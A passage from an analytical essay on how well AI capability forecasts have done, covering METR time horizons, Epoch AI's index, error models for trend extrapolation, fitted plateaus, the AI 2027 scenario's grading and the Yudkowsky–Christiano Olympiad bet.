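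Epoch AI also allows for errors in the scores. It re-estimates the whole index 500 times from resampled data, refits the line each time, adds the scatter and pools the results. Its 90% interval for 12 November runs from 164.5 to 174.1, which just includes Fable 5.2's score. The interval based only on the 13 central scores would have made that score look nearly impossible.

All of these bands assume that one straight line is correct and will stay correct. Kwa and colleagues ran similar perturbations, 10,000 for each source of noise, to estimate when AI will reach a one-month time horizon. Their central estimate was mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. Using only 2024 and 2025 data moved half the probability to 2027 or earlier, which is mostly outside that interval. They attribute most of their uncertainty to future changes in the trend and to whether the results carry over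 to real work, neither of which the simulation includes. *The Customer Is the Builder* resamples models 10,000 times, and its bands likewise leave out uncertainty about METR's choice of tasks.

A deeper problem is that the regression treats a model's deviation above the line as luck, which implies that the next model will fall back to the line on average. But if a company's good result came from a better training method, its next model will probably use that method too. Part of the deviation is then permanent, and later deviations add to it.

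### Farmer and Lafond's error model

A random walk with drift allows for this. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, used one to forecast the costs of technologies such as transistors, solar panels and chemicals. If $y_t$ is the logarithm of the cost in year $t$, then

$$y_t=y_{t-1}+\mu+n_t,$$

where $\mu$ is the average yearly change and $n_t$ is a random shock with standard deviation $K$. The forecast starts from the latest value and adds the average of the last $m$ yearly changes for each year ahead. After $\tau$ years the error is

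$$\mathcal{E}=\tau(\mu-\hat\mu)+\sum_{i=t+1}^{t+\tau}n_i,$$

where $\hat\mu$ is the estimate of $\mu$. The first term comes from getting the rate wrong, and the second is the sum of all the shocks since the forecast. Measured in yearly shocks of the estimated size, the typical (root-mean-square) error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{m-1}{m-3}}\times\sqrt{\tau\,(1+\tau/m)}.$$

The $\tau$ outside the brackets comes from the accumulating shocks and would remain even if we knew the rate perfectly. The $\tau/m$ comes from error in the estimated rate, which matters more the further ahead we look and less the more data we have. The fraction in front corrects for estimating $K$ from only a few changes. With $m=5$, a typical error is about 1.5 times the size of a typical yearly shock after one year and 7.7 times after ten.

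Farmer and Lafond tested whether real errors grow like this, using data on 53 technologies. For each possible year, they hid all later data, fitted the model to the previous five changes and forecast up to 20 years ahead. This produced 6,391 forecasts with known outcomes. Errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. This seems to be because a good year tends to be followed by another good year. When they added a term that carries 0.63 of each shock into the next year, a value chosen to match the size of the errors, the distribution of errors fitted well.

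This kind of replay accounts for breaks in a trend without modelling them. Several of the 53 technologies changed course, and the measured forecast errors already reflect those changes. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) objects that trend extrapolation assumes continuity and can't predict breakthroughs or plateaus. That is true of the central line, but error bars calibrated on many past trends already include some breaks of ordinary size. A forecaster needs a separate regime only if there is reason to expect a larger break, or to know its direction.

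The replay may slightly overstate how accurate the forecasts would have been, because Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 technologies whose costs showed no significant decline over the whole record. A forecaster partway through that record could not have known which trends would stall. However, they report that their results change little when they remove other data.

They found that technologies that improve faster are also noisier, with a yearly shock of roughly three quarters of the yearly improvement. AI's time horizon, which doubles every seven months, is improving faster than any of their 53 technologies, so applying this relation to it means extrapolating. The shock for one year would be a factor of about 2.5 in either direction, before allowing for error in the rate. If someone had forecast 18 hours, an outcome of 48 hours would therefore be unremarkable.

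The formula also applies directly to Epoch AI's 13 scores if the time between records replaces years. The comparison uses 90% intervals.

| Method | 9 November 2026 | End of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line plus scatter | 165 to 170 | 181 to 187 |
| Random walk with drift | 163 to 175 | 171 to 200 |

The two methods have similar central forecasts, but by the end of 2027 the random walk's interval is four times as wide. It is probably too wide for the next few months. In nine of the 11 pairs of consecutive steps between records, one step is above the average rate and the other is below it. Scatter around a fixed line produces this pattern, and so do errors in individual scores, which don't accumulate. But less than two years of data can't show whether the rate itself drifts slowly, and that drift matters for the end of 2027, so the wider interval is safer for that date.

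Agreement between two extrapolation methods is weaker evidence when both tend to make the same errors. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests that agreement between independent trend lines should raise our confidence, but two methods may not be independent. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts based on time with forecasts based on cumulative production, and in most cases the two missed in the same direction by a similar amount. Extrapolations of AI capability against time and against training compute could easily share errors too, since both use the same capability scores.

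### How long a trend lasts

Error bars from a single trend apply only while the trend continues, so it would help to know how likely it is to end. In May 2026 Scott Alexander proposed a default for people who know nothing about the causes, in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. The chance that a trend that has lasted $T$ years survives another $t$ years is

$$P(\text{survives }t\text{ more years})=\frac{T}{T+t}.$$

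The rule follows from assuming that we are looking at a random moment in the trend's life. If its total length is $L$, the fraction already past, $T/L$, is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The trend outlasts $T+t$ exactly when that fraction is below $T/(T+t)$, and the probability of this is $T/(T+t)$. The median remaining life is therefore $T$, the time it has already lasted. (The mean is infinite, so "on average" has to mean the median here.)

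Alexander dates the current era of AI from 2019, which makes it seven years old and gives a $2/9$, or 22%, chance of a change within two years. But Epoch AI's data suggest that the rate changed in September 2024. By November 2026 that trend had lasted two years and two months, and the same formula gives 48%. For the 13-month forecast above, the two start dates give 13% and 33%.

Both answers can be right because they are about different things. The 22% is the chance that AI stops improving roughly exponentially, at whatever rate, while the 48% is the chance that it departs from its recent rate. Anyone who uses the rule has to say which they mean and whether they think 2024 was a real break. The formula can't settle whether it was, so the rule requires an opinion about AI even though it appears not to.

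Alexander acknowledges some other weaknesses. The rule is meant only for cases of true ignorance, but forecasters do know something about how many data centres companies are building. Alexander calls 2019 a somewhat arbitrary starting year, and counting from 2017 lowers the 22% to 18%. The formula also implies that lifetimes follow a Pareto distribution, and Alexander admits not knowing what that means for AI.

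The assumption of a random moment is also doubtful. People ask how long a trend will last when something draws their attention to it, often just after it begins. One month after a break, the rule gives a 50% chance of another break within a month, which is implausible. The rule is more reasonable for a trend that has run for years, but the recent AI trend is still short enough for this problem to matter.

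The rule also doesn't predict the direction or size of the change. A speed-up and a plateau both count as the end of the trend, but they move a forecast in opposite directions. So a forecaster can't turn 22% or 48% into wider error bars without also estimating the new rate.

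## Check how single-trend forecasts have done

Farmer and Lafond could test their error bars on thousands of old forecasts. AI has far fewer forecasts to check, and most are less than two years old. Because the time horizon grows exponentially, it helps to measure errors in doublings. A forecast of 20 hours is one doubling too low if the outcome is 40 hours.

### Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026

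On 14 January 2026, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest time horizon that METR would report by the end of the year. Her 20th percentile was about 15 hours and her 80th about 40. She mostly extrapolated a single trend. Claude Opus 4.5 held the record at about five hours, and growth at the rate since 2019 would bring that to a little under 20 hours by December. She raised the estimate to 24 because the recent doubling time might be shorter.

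Claude Opus 4.6 came out three weeks later. METR first put its horizon at 14.5 hours, then corrected this to about 12 after finding a mistake in its fitting method, with a wide interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. By early February, half the doublings that Cotra's median allowed for the year had apparently happened. In March she wrote that the January forecast was much too conservative and guessed over 100 hours instead. Besides the noisy estimate, she relied on results from the longest tasks. Of the 19 tasks that METR thought would take people more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 had solved 14 at least once and four reliably.

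In November METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about a working week, according to Faisal. If we take that as 40 hours, the January median was about three quarters of a doubling too low, and the outcome was at her 80th percentile. The plain trend was a little over one doubling too low. A forecast of no change from five hours would have been three doublings too low, so even that slow trend removed well over half of the error.

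The March revision now looks worse than the forecast it replaced. A guess of 100 hours is 1.3 doublings above 40 hours. Working back from 40 hours with a doubling time of four months gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 8 hours, well inside METR's interval. Cotra probably started from a measurement that was too high and carried that error into the revision. A newer model could still prove the revision right before the year ends.

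All of this depends on an uncertain outcome. Two of the three figures in Cotra's forecast, the median and the 80th percentile, were above the 16 hours at which METR calls its old suite unreliable, so the forecast could only be checked with a new suite. Most human times in the new suite are estimates, and the old suite was little better for long tasks, since METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks above eight hours. ErnestScribbler thinks a systematic error in human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3, which is larger than a miss by a factor of 1.7.

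The ECI provides a partial check, since it doesn't use human times. In January the top score was 154 and rising by 15.5 points a year, which gives a little over 169 for the end of December. Cotra's median was 169. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November, so this forecast was also too low, by about four months of progress. Revisions to the index could explain part of the difference.

### METR's lines from March 2025

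Kwa and colleagues published two trend lines in March 2025. One covers models since 2019 and doubles every seven months, and the other is fitted only to models from 2024 and 2025 and doubles every four months. The table starts both lines at Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a horizon of one hour in February 2025.

| Model and date | Seven-month line | Four-month line | Measured | Miss of the seven-month line |
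|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 1.7 hours | 2.5 hours | 3.6 hours | 1.1 doublings |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 2.4 hours | 4.8 hours | 5.3 hours | 1.1 doublings |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 3.1 hours | 7.2 hours | 12 hours | 2.0 doublings |
| GPT-6 Astra, November 2026 | 8 hours | 37 hours | about 40 hours | 2.3 doublings |

The seven-month line was too low every time, by a factor of five by November 2026, and would not have reached 40 hours until spring 2028. The four-month line did very well, never missing by more than three quarters of a doubling. Both lines come from the same paper and the same kind of fit, so whether single-trend extrapolation succeeded depended on the data window. It would be hindsight to say that forecasters should have known which line to choose, because the seven-month line rested on six years of data and the four-month line on seven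 models.

Later extrapolations had the same trouble. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, written when Opus 4.6 held the record, gives 2028 for week-long tasks, 2029 for month-long ones and 2031 for year-long ones. If a week means 40 working hours, those dates fit the trend from 2019, with its seven-month doubling time, and the 2028 date was more than a year too late. Extending the same slope from Opus 4.6's 12 hours would have given February 2027 for week-long tasks, about three months late. When the latest observation is far above the fitted line, as it was here, the choice of starting point can matter as much as the slope.

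*METR Time Horizons* used the faster rate, about tenfold a year, and predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027. Extending that rate from Opus 4.5's time horizon of five hours gives 50 hours for November 2026, which was slightly too high. METR's November report gave a doubling time of 3.6 months, which is also about tenfold a year, so growth had not slowed by then.

Whether forecasts were too high or too low depends on which outcome we score. At 80% success, Naam finds that *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which progress accelerates sharply, implies horizons 111 times those OpenAI reports for its employees' tasks and 114 times those Google reports. Some of that gap comes from how the companies count tasks, but a forecaster interested in office work would still conclude that forecasts had been much too high. During the same months, the seven-month line was too low on METR's tasks.

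### Forecasts for 2025 that were too high

In 2025 the people who expected a break in the trend were often the ones who missed. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) describes arguments that had made very fast progress seem plausible, for example a time horizon of eight hours by that summer. METR's figure for GPT-5 was 2 hours 17 minutes, so this scenario was 1.8 doublings too high, while the seven-month line was less than half a doubling too low. (On METR's enlarged suite GPT-5 later scored 3.6 hours. Changing the tasks moved the outcome by more than the trend had missed it.)

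A public survey in late 2024 asked forecasters to predict benchmark scores for the end of 2025, and they used judgement as well as trends. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, three of its members overestimated progress on either SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, or RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. The survey's combined forecast was too low on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. Cotra's entries were too high on almost every benchmark. The main exception was FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The best score on it rose from about 2% to 24% a week after she submitted her forecast, when OpenAI announced o3.

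AI forecasts since 2024 have erred in both directions. Forecasters who had just seen models fall short of their expectations lowered their forecasts in 2025, and many raised them again a few months later. For instance, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* raises its author's probability that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. It also predicts time horizons of years to decades by the end of 2026 on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, though nobody has a task suite that could test this prediction.

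### Steinhardt's 2021 contest

An older set of forecasts missed by more. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, paid for a contest in which forecasters predicted the best scores on four benchmarks up to 2025. His *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022) compares the predictions for June 2022 with the actual scores.

| Benchmark | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
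| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% | 37.6 points too low |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 57.1% | 67.5% | 10.4 points too low |
| Something-Something V2 (actions in video) | 73.0% | 75.3% | 2.3 points too low |
| CIFAR-10 (images altered to fool the model) | 70.4% | 66.6% | 3.8 points too high |

The record MATH score in 2021 was 6.9%, and the forecasters expected scores to reach about 52% in 2025. Google's Minerva, a language model with extra training on mathematical text, reached 50.3% on the last day of the contest's first year, three years ahead of the forecast.

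Part of the miss comes from the percentage scale, because a forecaster who sees 6.9% can easily expect small steps to continue. In percentage points, the real gain was 7.5 times the predicted one. On the log-odds scale, which straightens an S-shaped curve, it was 3.9 times as large:

$$\frac{\log\frac{0.503}{0.497}-\log\frac{0.069}{0.931}}{\log\frac{0.127}{0.873}-\log\frac{0.069}{0.931}}\approx 3.9.$$

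A better scale would therefore have helped, but the forecast would still have been badly wrong.

I wouldn't be fair to count this as a defeat for trend extrapolation, though.

MATH was only five months old when the contest opened, and its one or two scores were too few to fit a trend. The forecasters were using judgement about how quickly models would improve on a new kind of test.

### Errors in the trend and errors in the threshold

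Many forecasts ask when a trend will reach a level at which something important happens. Such a forecast can be wrong about the trend, about the level, or about both. For a time horizon that is now $H_0$ and doubles every $D$ months, the wait until it reaches a threshold $H^*$ is

$$t^*=D\log_2\frac{H^*}{H_0}.$$

If the true threshold is $k$ times higher than the forecaster thought, the wait grows by $D\log_2 k$. With a seven-month doubling time, a tenfold error adds 23 months, so Kwa and colleagues could say that their broad conclusion would hold even if their measurements were off by a factor of 10. But an error in $D$ multiplies the whole wait, so it shifts the forecast more when the threshold is further away.

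The threshold was far more uncertain in Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors", written for Open Philanthropy. Cotra estimated when someone could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution's. She extended trends in hardware prices, spending and algorithms, and compared the result with several guesses at the training compute required. One guess started from the computation a human brain performs while growing up, about $10^{24}$ operations before adjustments. Another used all the computation performed by animals' nervous systems over the course of evolution, about $10^{41}$ operations. Cotra weighted each guess, so the forecast was a mixture over thresholds that used roughly one set of trends. Its median was about 2050.

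We can't check that date yet, but we can check one of the trends. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute needed for a given result every two to three years, which is about a fivefold reduction over six years. Epoch AI later estimated that the compute needed for language models halved about every eight months, or about 500-fold over six years. At the sixfold yearly rate that Ho and colleagues estimate, the reduction would be more than 40,000-fold. If either rate held throughout, Cotra's assumption underestimated progress by two to four orders of magnitude. That error is large, but much smaller than the 17 orders of magnitude between the two anchors. In 2022 Cotra moved the median to about 2040.

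Cotra treated the two kinds of uncertainty separately in her 2026 forecasts. Between January and March, she more than quadrupled her estimate of the year-end time horizon. But she kept her probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of the year at about 10%, because she doubted that being able to do longer software tasks would be enough on its own.

### Solar power and the case for a straight line

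Outside AI, the best-known success for trend extrapolation is solar power. In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar power would fall between 2010 and 2020, all from the large energy and climate models that governments use. The average projected fall was 2.6% a year and all were below 6%, but costs actually fell by 15% a year.

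Over ten years, the average projected decline of 2.6% a year would have left costs at 77% of their original level, while the actual decline of 15% a year left them at 20%. Extending the earlier decline of about 10% a year would have given a forecast of 35%. That is 1.8 times the actual cost, while the average projection was almost four times the actual cost.

Official scenarios for solar deployment had a similar problem. Astral Codex Ten describes a chart by the researcher Auke Hoekstra that compares real solar installations, which keep growing, with scenarios from successive editions of the International Energy Agency's yearly *World Energy Outlook*, in which installations level off almost at once. The agency presents these as scenarios based on government policy, not as predictions, which excuses some of the error, but a scenario that has to be revised upward every year is a poor guide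 to what will happen. United Nations projections of falling birth rates also repeatedly showed the decline slowing before it did.

People cite solar power because its trend lasted, so it is weak evidence of how often trends last. The same post gives the airspeed record as a counterexample. The record rose through several generations of engine, then stopped at about 3,500 km/h and has stayed there for decades. Someone who extended that trend in the 1970s would have been further off each year.

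### Damped trends in forecasting competitions

Forecasting competitions avoid this selection problem by testing methods on thousands of series at once. They support a more cautious rule than the solar record does. In 1985 Everette Gardner and Ed McKenzie proposed a damped trend, in which each future step is a fixed fraction $\phi$ of the one before:

$$\hat y_{t+h}=y_t+b\,(\phi+\phi^2+\dots+\phi^h).$$

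Here $y_t$ is the current level, $b$ is the current growth per period and $h$ is the number of periods ahead. The forecast is a straight line when $\phi=1$, but with any smaller value it gradually flattens, and total future growth can't exceed $b\phi/(1-\phi)$.

Damping has done well in the forecasting competitions that the statistician Spyros Makridakis organised. In the fourth, held in 2018 with 100,000 time series, the damped trend method had an average error of about 12.7%. The standard undamped method had an average error of about 13.8%, which was worse than the roughly 13.1% for a method with no trend.

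Damping would have made forecasts of the time horizon less accurate. A forecaster in November 2025 who started from five hours with a four-month doubling time and set $\phi=0.95$ per month would have predicted 23 hours for a year later. The undamped line gives 40 hours, and the figure in METR's report is about 40. The damped forecast could also never exceed about 135 hours. A Wharton team that fitted a full plateau to METR's data also forecast poorly.

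The two records differ partly because they cover different kinds of data. Most of the competition series are business, economic and demographic data, in which recent growth is often noise or part of a cycle. Damping helps there because it keeps the forecaster from extending growth that was never a trend. Solar costs had been falling for decades, for reasons that still applied, and the data had much less noise. AI capability seems closer to solar power in this respect, but its recent rate of progress has a much shorter history, so a little damping seems reasonable in forecasts several years ahead.

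### Trends compared with expert judgement

Reviews of old technology forecasts mostly find that quantitative methods were more accurate than opinion. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, tested nine features of past forecasts and found that only the method and the time span had a significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative methods did better than qualitative ones, and short-range forecasts did better than long-range ones. Quantitative methods were better at predicting when events would happen, although a larger share of the events that experts predicted did eventually happen.

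Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) made a more direct comparison in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition*. They compared experts' past forecasts of the 2019 costs of six energy technologies with forecasts from simple cost trends that used only data from before each forecast date. The trend forecasts' medians were closer to the actual costs, and their ranges contained those costs much more often. However, both the experts and the trend forecasts underestimated progress in almost every case.

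That may not be enough reason for an AI forecaster to adjust every trend upward. Fye and colleagues found that forecasts were about as likely to put an event too late as too early. Meng and colleagues attribute the shared error in their data to policies and market changes that affected the whole energy sector, so their six technologies may amount to only one piece of evidence about the direction of forecast errors.

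### How few independent cases there are

The AI record has the same weakness to a greater degree. METR's seven-month line, Cotra's January forecast and the dates in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* all use the same measurements, and all underestimated progress because growth since 2024 has been faster than before. The ECI forecast uses different tests but many of the same models, so these four failures are not independent and should not be counted separately.

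If we group forecast errors by cause, there are perhaps three episodes. Language models improved faster than forecasters expected in 2021 and 2022, more slowly than many expected on several benchmarks in 2025, and faster than expected again in 2026. If overestimates and underestimates were equally likely, we would still see underestimates in at least two of three episodes half the time. The record therefore gives almost no support for a general rule that AI forecasts are too low.

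The track record supports single-trend forecasts more strongly over short periods. In forecasts about a year ahead, trend lines with quite different slopes came within about two doublings of the measured horizon, and all of them beat an assumption of no change. By 21 months, the faster line was still close, but the slower one was off by a factor of five. Nobody has yet scored a time-horizon forecast over five years, because METR published the measure only in March 2025.

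## Check how forecasts of plateaus, jumps and takeoff have done

Some forecasters expected the trend to change, and a few gave dates and numbers. When a forecast is about the time horizon, we can measure its error in doublings, as we did for the straight-line forecasts.

### A plateau fitted to METR's data

The most detailed plateau forecast came from three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, took METR's horizons for 15 record-setting models, ending with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025, and fitted a logistic curve:

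$$h(t)=\frac{L}{1+e^{-k(t-t_0)}}.$$

Here $L$ is the ceiling, $k$ is the early growth rate, and $t_0$ is the inflection point, when the horizon gains the most hours per month. METR had reported that a fit of this kind put the inflection point far in the future, but Ge and colleagues dated it to 6 June 2025, which had already passed.

They also built a second model to explain why progress might slow. It has one S-curve, $b(t)$, for the ability of the base model and another, $r(t)$, for reasoning, which developers began to train explicitly with OpenAI's o1 in 2024:

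$$h(t)=\gamma_1\,b(t)\,\big(1+\gamma_2\,r(t)\big).$$

The reasoning term is zero for models without that training. In the fitted version, base ability reaches its inflection point on 21 November 2024 and reasoning reaches its own on 6 June 2026. Because the two parts are multiplied together, a new technology can keep the total growing after an old one levels off. If no third technology arrives, the total levels off too. Ge and colleagues leave it to others to judge whether another breakthrough is likely.

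They argued for the plateau partly by comparing how well each curve fits the data. The table converts their mean squared errors into typical errors in minutes.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| One S-curve | 27 | 5 minutes |
| S-curves for base ability and reasoning | 204 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 minutes |
| Flexible curves (splines) for both | 512 | 23 minutes |
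| Exponentials for both | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

This table is much weaker evidence than it looks. METR's exponential is the special case of the last row's model in which reasoning adds nothing. If both had been fitted to minimise the same error, the last row could not have come out worse, yet its error is eight times as large. The differences therefore depend heavily on which error each fit minimised, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge. The single S-curve was fitted to minimise errors in minutes, the same measure the table uses, while METR minimised errors in the logarithm.

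Scoring errors in minutes also gives the newest models nearly all the weight. Missing GPT-5's 137-minute horizon by 10% adds 188 to the sum of squared errors, while estimating a five-minute horizon at 30 seconds adds only 20. A curve can therefore fit the early models badly and still score well if it passes close to the last few points.

The forecast failed almost at once. A logistic curve reaches its inflection point at exactly half its ceiling. This curve's inflection point falls two months before GPT-5 came out, so its ceiling can't be much above twice GPT-5's horizon, or about 4.6 hours. Claude Opus 4.5 reached about five hours in November 2025, five days after the last model in the data and 11 weeks before the date on the preprint. In February 2026, even the bottom of the wide interval for Opus 4.6, 5.3 hours, was above the ceiling. Astral Codex Ten ranks the paper first in a "hall of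 fame" of plateaus that forecasters announced too early. After one year, the curve was at least three doublings below GPT-6 Astra's horizon of about 40 hours.

The two-part model flattens a little later, after roughly following METR's exponential until July 2026. But both curves were already too low before they separated, because a seven-month doubling time gives a time horizon of only about five hours for that July.

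Ge and colleagues say they wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own. Their narrower claim, that data up to late 2025 could not rule out a plateau, is still right, but the same data also could not support any particular ceiling.

### Why early data barely constrain a ceiling

Long before the inflection, the logistic formula reduces to

$$h(t)\approx L\,e^{-kt_0}\,e^{kt}.$$

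The data then determine $k$ and the product $Le^{-kt_0}$, but not $L$. Doubling the ceiling and moving the inflection later by $\ln 2/k$ gives the same early curve.

A logistic curve falls below the matching exponential by a fraction of exactly $h/L$, where $h$ is the current horizon and $L$ is the ceiling. At a horizon of five hours, a ceiling of 50 hours puts the curve 10% below the exponential, and a ceiling of 5,000 hours puts it 0.1% below. The 2025 models in METR's table typically lay about 26% from their trend line, so nobody could have told these two ceilings apart.

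The same difficulty affected people who expected fast progress. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tried to predict when AI would match the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning problems, which it estimated would take a score of 1.5. It fitted a logistic curve with an assumed ceiling of 2.0 and reported that ceilings from 1.75 to 2.25 made little difference. The computational physicist titotal points out in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* that all of these ceilings are above the target, and that with a ceiling of 1.4 AI would never reach it. When titotal estimated the ceiling from the data instead of assuming it, the fitted curve showed AI almost at the ceiling already.

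### Claims that scaling had hit a wall

In November 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pre-training had plateaued. (Pre-training is the first stage, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text.) He may have been roughly right about pre-training. The curve that Ge and colleagues fitted for base models has its inflection point in the same month, though that date is very uncertain. In early 2026 the AI Futures Project guessed that no company had yet done a much larger training run than the one for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025.

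Many people took such remarks to mean that AI progress as a whole was about to stall, but it didn't. The ECI had started rising roughly twice as fast earlier in 2024, and it kept up that pace as reasoning models arrived. A forecaster who hears that one input has stopped helping still needs to ask what developers will do instead.

*My AI Predictions for 2027* (Lunt, 2025) made the broader claim explicitly, arguing that large language models are good at "shallow" thinking, such as recall and step-by-step logic, but that their design prevents the "deep" thinking that produces new ideas. For instance, GPT-3 has only 96 layers, which limits how many steps it can take before producing each piece of text. Lunt predicted that people would broadly acknowledge a plateau by the end of 2027. That date is a year away, but so far neither the ECI nor the time horizon shows a plateau.

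### AI 2027

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes a takeoff month by month. In the scenario, AI becomes a superhuman coder in March 2027 and superintelligent within the year. The scenario includes enough numbers to be checked properly, and its authors have checked it themselves.

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the actual pace of progress with the scenario's pace for each numerical prediction. Overall, progress was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted.

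| Prediction | Scenario | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Speed-up of AI software research | | Behind pace |

The 0.65 figure depends on how the predictions are grouped. Seven of the 15 were about computing power, which grew mostly on schedule. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean pace of 0.75 and a median of 0.84. The team preferred to average over categories so that computing power would not dominate.

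At 0.65 times the scenario's pace, the 21 months from April 2025 to the start of 2027 would take 32 months, and the takeoff would begin in late 2027 and finish in mid-2029. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside check, found that the scenario's August 2025 predictions came true about a month late. Five months of predicted progress therefore took six months, a pace of 0.83, which is well within the range of the team's own averages.

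Later grades for *AI 2027* were higher. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, put actual progress at 0.7 to 0.9 times the scenario's pace. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of results with forecasts by superforecasters, AI researchers and company leaders, and found *AI 2027* among the most accurate. In September 2026, for example, Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $65 billion, compared with $38 billion for the scenario's largest company.

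However, scoring a forecast by pace is lenient when its curve gets steeper. According to the AI Futures Project, a typical path at the scenario's speed reaches an 80% time horizon of 120 hours (about three working weeks) by the end of 2026. In October, Todd thought the actual horizon was on track for six hours. If that is right, the scenario's path will be more than four doublings too high, a larger miss than the Wharton S-curve's. Both grades can be fair, because the path is so steep by late 2026 that a delay of a few months puts the actual horizon several doublings below it.

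The path is steep largely because of the model's assumptions. The original model gave about 40% probability to superexponential growth. In that case, the 80% time horizon starts at 15 minutes and first doubles in 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. titotal notes that such a curve becomes infinite after $4.5/0.1=45$ months, regardless of the starting horizon or the horizon a superhuman coder needs. Even so, the first version put no error range on the 10%.

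titotal also fitted two superexponential curves, each with three free parameters, to METR's data. They matched it almost equally well, but by 2030 one was infinite and the other had reached a few months. Early data say as little about how sharply a curve will bend upward as they do about where it will level off.

Another of titotal's criticisms is about the model's use of regimes. *AI 2027* gave another 40% or so to a curve it called exponential, but assumed in every branch that AI would speed up AI research. The "exponential" branch therefore accelerated too, and the mixture was less varied than its labels suggested. The best-known graph in *AI 2027* didn't come from the model. At the end of 2025, the 80% horizon was on schedule compared with runs of the model that match the scenario, with a pace of 1.04, but its pace was 0.66 compared with the published graph.

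In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues concluded that one part of their scenario was happening early. They calculated from METR's estimate for Anthropic that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which the scenario doesn't reach until five months later.

That lead depends on a disputed estimate. METR puts the total speed-up between 1.3 and 3. If AI's share of the acceleration is 80% on a logarithmic scale, so that a factor of 2 becomes $2^{0.8}\approx 1.7$, AI's part is between 1.2 and 2.4. At the low end, the lead would probably disappear. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks that extra computing power for experiments probably explains part of the acceleration. Tadepalli also argues that, even if METR is right, its estimate covers only the automation of AI research. It doesn't show that automated researchers could quickly build AI that beats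 experts at everything else, which is the step that sceptics doubt most.

### The Olympiad bet

Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about whether takeoff would be continuous, so they looked for a nearer event on which their views differed. They chose the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest of six problems for school students. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records that Christiano gave an 8% chance, and Yudkowsky at least 16%, that an AI built before the contest would win gold under the contest's time limits in at least one year from 2022 to 2025.

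In July 2025 Google and OpenAI each announced that a language model had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, just enough for gold. Christiano confirmed that Yudkowsky had won their bet.

Christiano had also said in advance how much credit Yudkowsky should get for a win. A forecaster who gives probability $p$ to what happens scores $\log_2 p$ bits, so Yudkowsky's lead was

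$$\log_2\frac{0.16}{0.08}=1\text{ bit}.$$

Without a gold medal, Christiano would have led by $\log_2(0.92/0.84)$, or about an eighth of a bit. Yudkowsky's one-bit lead means that someone who had trusted both equally should now give him twice as much weight as Christiano. That update may be too large, since Christiano later added that neither of them had thought carefully about the question and that it would be reasonable to update less.

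Both men thought gold unlikely, and other people forecast it better. An early prediction market on the question traded at 58% before one bettor pushed it down to 40%. Someone who forecast 40% would have beaten Yudkowsky by 1.3 bits, which is more than his margin over Christiano, and would not have needed any view about takeoff to do so.

Christiano had explained in advance why the bet was a poor test of his prediction of smooth progress. Theorem proving had almost no trend to extrapolate, and companies had invested little in it, whereas his prediction applies to crowded fields in which many people are already looking for improvements. He still said that a gold medal might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, which would multiply the odds by 2.3, an update of slightly more than one bit.

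The result also depended partly on luck in the choice of problems. According to Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), the five that the models solved were no harder than problems AI could already do, and the sixth was far beyond anything it had managed. With slightly different problems, the same models could have earned a silver medal or a perfect score. Before the contest, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* had warned that even a gold medal for AlphaProof, Google's specialised prover, might reveal nothing new.

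The medal also fits easily with continuous progress, because Google's AI had reached the silver standard a year earlier. To separate the two views, we would need many events for which they imply very different probabilities. Yudkowsky and Christiano had trouble finding one. They also looked for something that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely and Christiano did not, but found no clear disagreement they could settle in time.

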